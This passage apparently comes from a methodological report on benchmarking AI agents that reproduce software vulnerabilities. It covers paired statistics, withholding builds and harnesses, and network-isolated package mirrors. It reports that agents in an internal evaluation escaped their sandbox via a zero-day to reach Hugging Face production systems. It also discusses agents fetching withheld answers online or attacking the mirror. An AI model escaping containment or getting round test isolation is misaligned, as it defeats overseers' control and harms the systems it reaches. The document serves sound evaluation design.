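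### A paired result with and without the harness

In an invented test, an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks with a harness and 30 of the same tasks without one. The evaluator also needs to know which tasks changed:

| | Solved without the harness | Failed without the harness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with the harness | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Failed with the harness | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

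Without the harness, the agent lost 28 tasks and gained eight. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these 36 tasks:

McNemar's statistic = (lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (28 − 8)² / 36 ≈ 11.1

If the harness made no difference, a task would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 about 5 percent of the time and reach 11.1 about once in 1,000 tests, so the result is strong evidence that the harness helped this agent.

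Without the harness, the success rate fell by 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 31. The statistic doesn't measure the size of this effect. The agent kept 60 percent of its successes, which is a rough estimate of the harness factor in the chain formula. That estimate also includes the value of any information the harness gave about the input format.

The eight gains could be real improvements, because an agent's own harness might avoid an easy hang that blocks the supplied one, as in the PDFBox case. Removing help from a system occasionally has this effect. When Sheng and colleagues switched off the part of FuzzingBrain V2 that verifies suspected bugs, it found 30 planted bugs instead of 36. But it also found a bug that the full system had missed, probably because it got past another bug that had blocked the full system.

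The gains could also be due to chance. When Codex attempted 20 of the CyberBinGym tasks three times each, it solved an average of 68.3 percent per run, but solved 90 percent at least once. The evaluator can estimate this variation by doing two identical runs of the version with everything supplied. If about eight tasks also change from failure to success between those runs, chance alone could explain the gains.

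Running each task several times gives a steadier comparison. *SecProbe* (2026) made easy, medium and hard versions of 30 coding-security tasks and ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on each. The pass rate fell from 44.0 percent on the easy versions to 13.3 percent on the hard ones, but only 73.3 percent of the tasks followed the expected order across all three versions, so a large average effect may not appear in an individual task.

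A hundred tasks may be too few to detect the effect of a less important aid. If removing the build made the agent fail 14 tasks it had solved and solve six it had failed, its success rate would fall by eight percentage points, but the statistic would be only 3.2. With 300 tasks and the same proportions, the statistic would be 9.6.

McNemar's test also assumes that the tasks are independent, which is especially problematic when the evaluator withholds the build. Suppose the 100 tasks come from 20 projects with five bugs each. An agent that can't compile four of the projects could fail 20 tasks because of four build failures, and the test would count those tasks as 20 independent failures. The evaluator can avoid this by using one bug per project or, if projects have several bugs, by grouping the results by project in the analysis.

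### Downloads without access to the answers

Compiling an unfamiliar project usually requires downloading compilers, libraries and sometimes parts of the project itself. When the build comes with the task, the agent can work offline. In FuzzingBrain-Bench, for example, Sheng and colleagues ran every shell command without network access. If a test withheld the build and also blocked network access, many projects would be impossible to compile unless the necessary packages were available locally.

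Open internet access would defeat the purpose of the test. OSS-Fuzz's Dockerfiles, build scripts and harnesses are public, so the agent could download the files that the evaluator had removed. FuzzAgent, for example, searches the web for build instructions and could find a ready-made build. *VEX-Bench* can allow web searches because its answers come from its own experts and aren't public, whereas fixes for OSS-Fuzz bugs usually are.

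A network connection can also let the agent escape its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Zhang and colleagues recount in the decoy study that, in July 2026, agents in an internal evaluation used a zero-day to escape their sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) checked five agent benchmarks for nine factors that can distort results, and none addressed all nine. PatchAgent addressed the most, but it lacked network isolation and didn't fully remove the answers from the Git history.

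The usual remedy is a package mirror, a local server with copies of the software that a build might need. Setting one up for this test takes five steps:

1. Compile each project once and record everything it downloads, including source code that the build fetches from other repositories.
2. Copy those files to the mirror along with a large selection of other packages. A mirror with only the necessary packages would give the agent the list of dependencies.
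3. Remove packages of the target project, including its source code and later versions.
4. Let the agent's container connect only to the mirror, and run the software that contacts the model outside the container.
5. Record every request, and check the logs for attempts to reach anything else.

Wijayadi and colleagues used a less restrictive setup. They disabled web search but let agents reach model providers, the Python package index and the official Ubuntu and Debian repositories through a proxy server. This blocks most websites but leaves a live connection to Debian's repositories, which contain source code and security patches for many open-source libraries, so an agent could in principle download what the test withholds. A frozen mirror with the target removed would prevent that.

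A capable agent might attack the mirror too. The server should therefore hold no passwords and have no outside connection of its own.

Even a perfect mirror can't remove what a model learned in training, and many OSS-Fuzz scripts have been public for years. Projects outside OSS-Fuzz would give a cleaner test if the evaluators wrote the builds and harnesses themselves and kept them private. Lyu and colleagues found that setting up two harness generators by hand took an average of eight hours per library for one and twelve for the other. At that pace, preparing 50 projects would take 400 to 600 hours.

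### Published withholding experiments

Several published experiments withhold one of these aids or start without them. The table gives success rates for triggering the intended bug, except in the last row.

| Experiment | Aid withheld | Result with it | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1, 1,507 tasks | Bug description | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, Codex, 20 tasks | Fixed program | 90% | 55% |
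| Wijayadi and colleagues, Codex, 50 tasks | Bug description | 86% | 90% |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, Kimi K3, 50 tasks | Bug description | 70% | 64% |
| He and colleagues, five models, 30 flaws | Prepared environment | No matching runs | 5.3% of model–flaw pairs |
| Lyu and colleagues, FuzzAgent, 20 libraries | Build, harness and location | No matching runs | 102 new bugs |

The 35-point drop in the second row comes from only 20 tasks. The totals are consistent with seven to nine losses and zero to two gains. Depending on the split, an exact McNemar's test gives a 1.6 to 6.5 percent probability of a result at least this uneven by chance alone. Codex could also use the fixed program to check whether an input crashed only the vulnerable version, so the program gave it more than a location.

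If the repeated runs used the same 20 tasks, a typical run with both programs would succeed about 68 percent of the time, and the drop to 55 percent would be only 13 points.

The ReproBench result in the table can't show how much the missing environment mattered, because all 450 runs started from the catalogue number and none started with the firmware already running. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), a related study of 80 known web vulnerabilities, found that agents did well on simple flaws in libraries but consistently failed when they needed an environment with several components and a login. Those flaws may also have been harder in other ways.

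A vulnerability description can matter less to a specialised fuzzer than to a language model. When *Triggering and Detecting Exploitable Library Vulnerability from the Client* (2026) removed the information that its directed fuzzer, LiveFuzz, takes from these descriptions, the average time to trigger a flaw rose to 1.21 times the original. The ablation included only cases where fuzzing had exposed the flaw within 24 hours, so it doesn't show the effect on harder bugs.

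For harnesses, the closest experiment is the QuartetFuzz ablation, which hid the existing harness for each of 100 functions. It measured whether the agent could write a working replacement, not whether it could then find a bug with it. The Janus ablation by Zhang and colleagues withheld guidance for individual parts of harness writing. It also measured harnesses and coverage, and had no set of known bugs for the agent to find.

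None of these experiments compares the same agent on the same bugs with all three aids and without any of them. Laboratories and government evaluators may have run such a test on their own models. FuzzAgent comes closest, because it starts from source code without a build, a harness or a known location. But Lyu and colleagues compared it with other systems, for which people had done the preparation. A controlled test could run FuzzAgent on old releases of the same 20 libraries, with and without the existing builds, harnesses and bug descriptions, and let it download packages only from a mirror.
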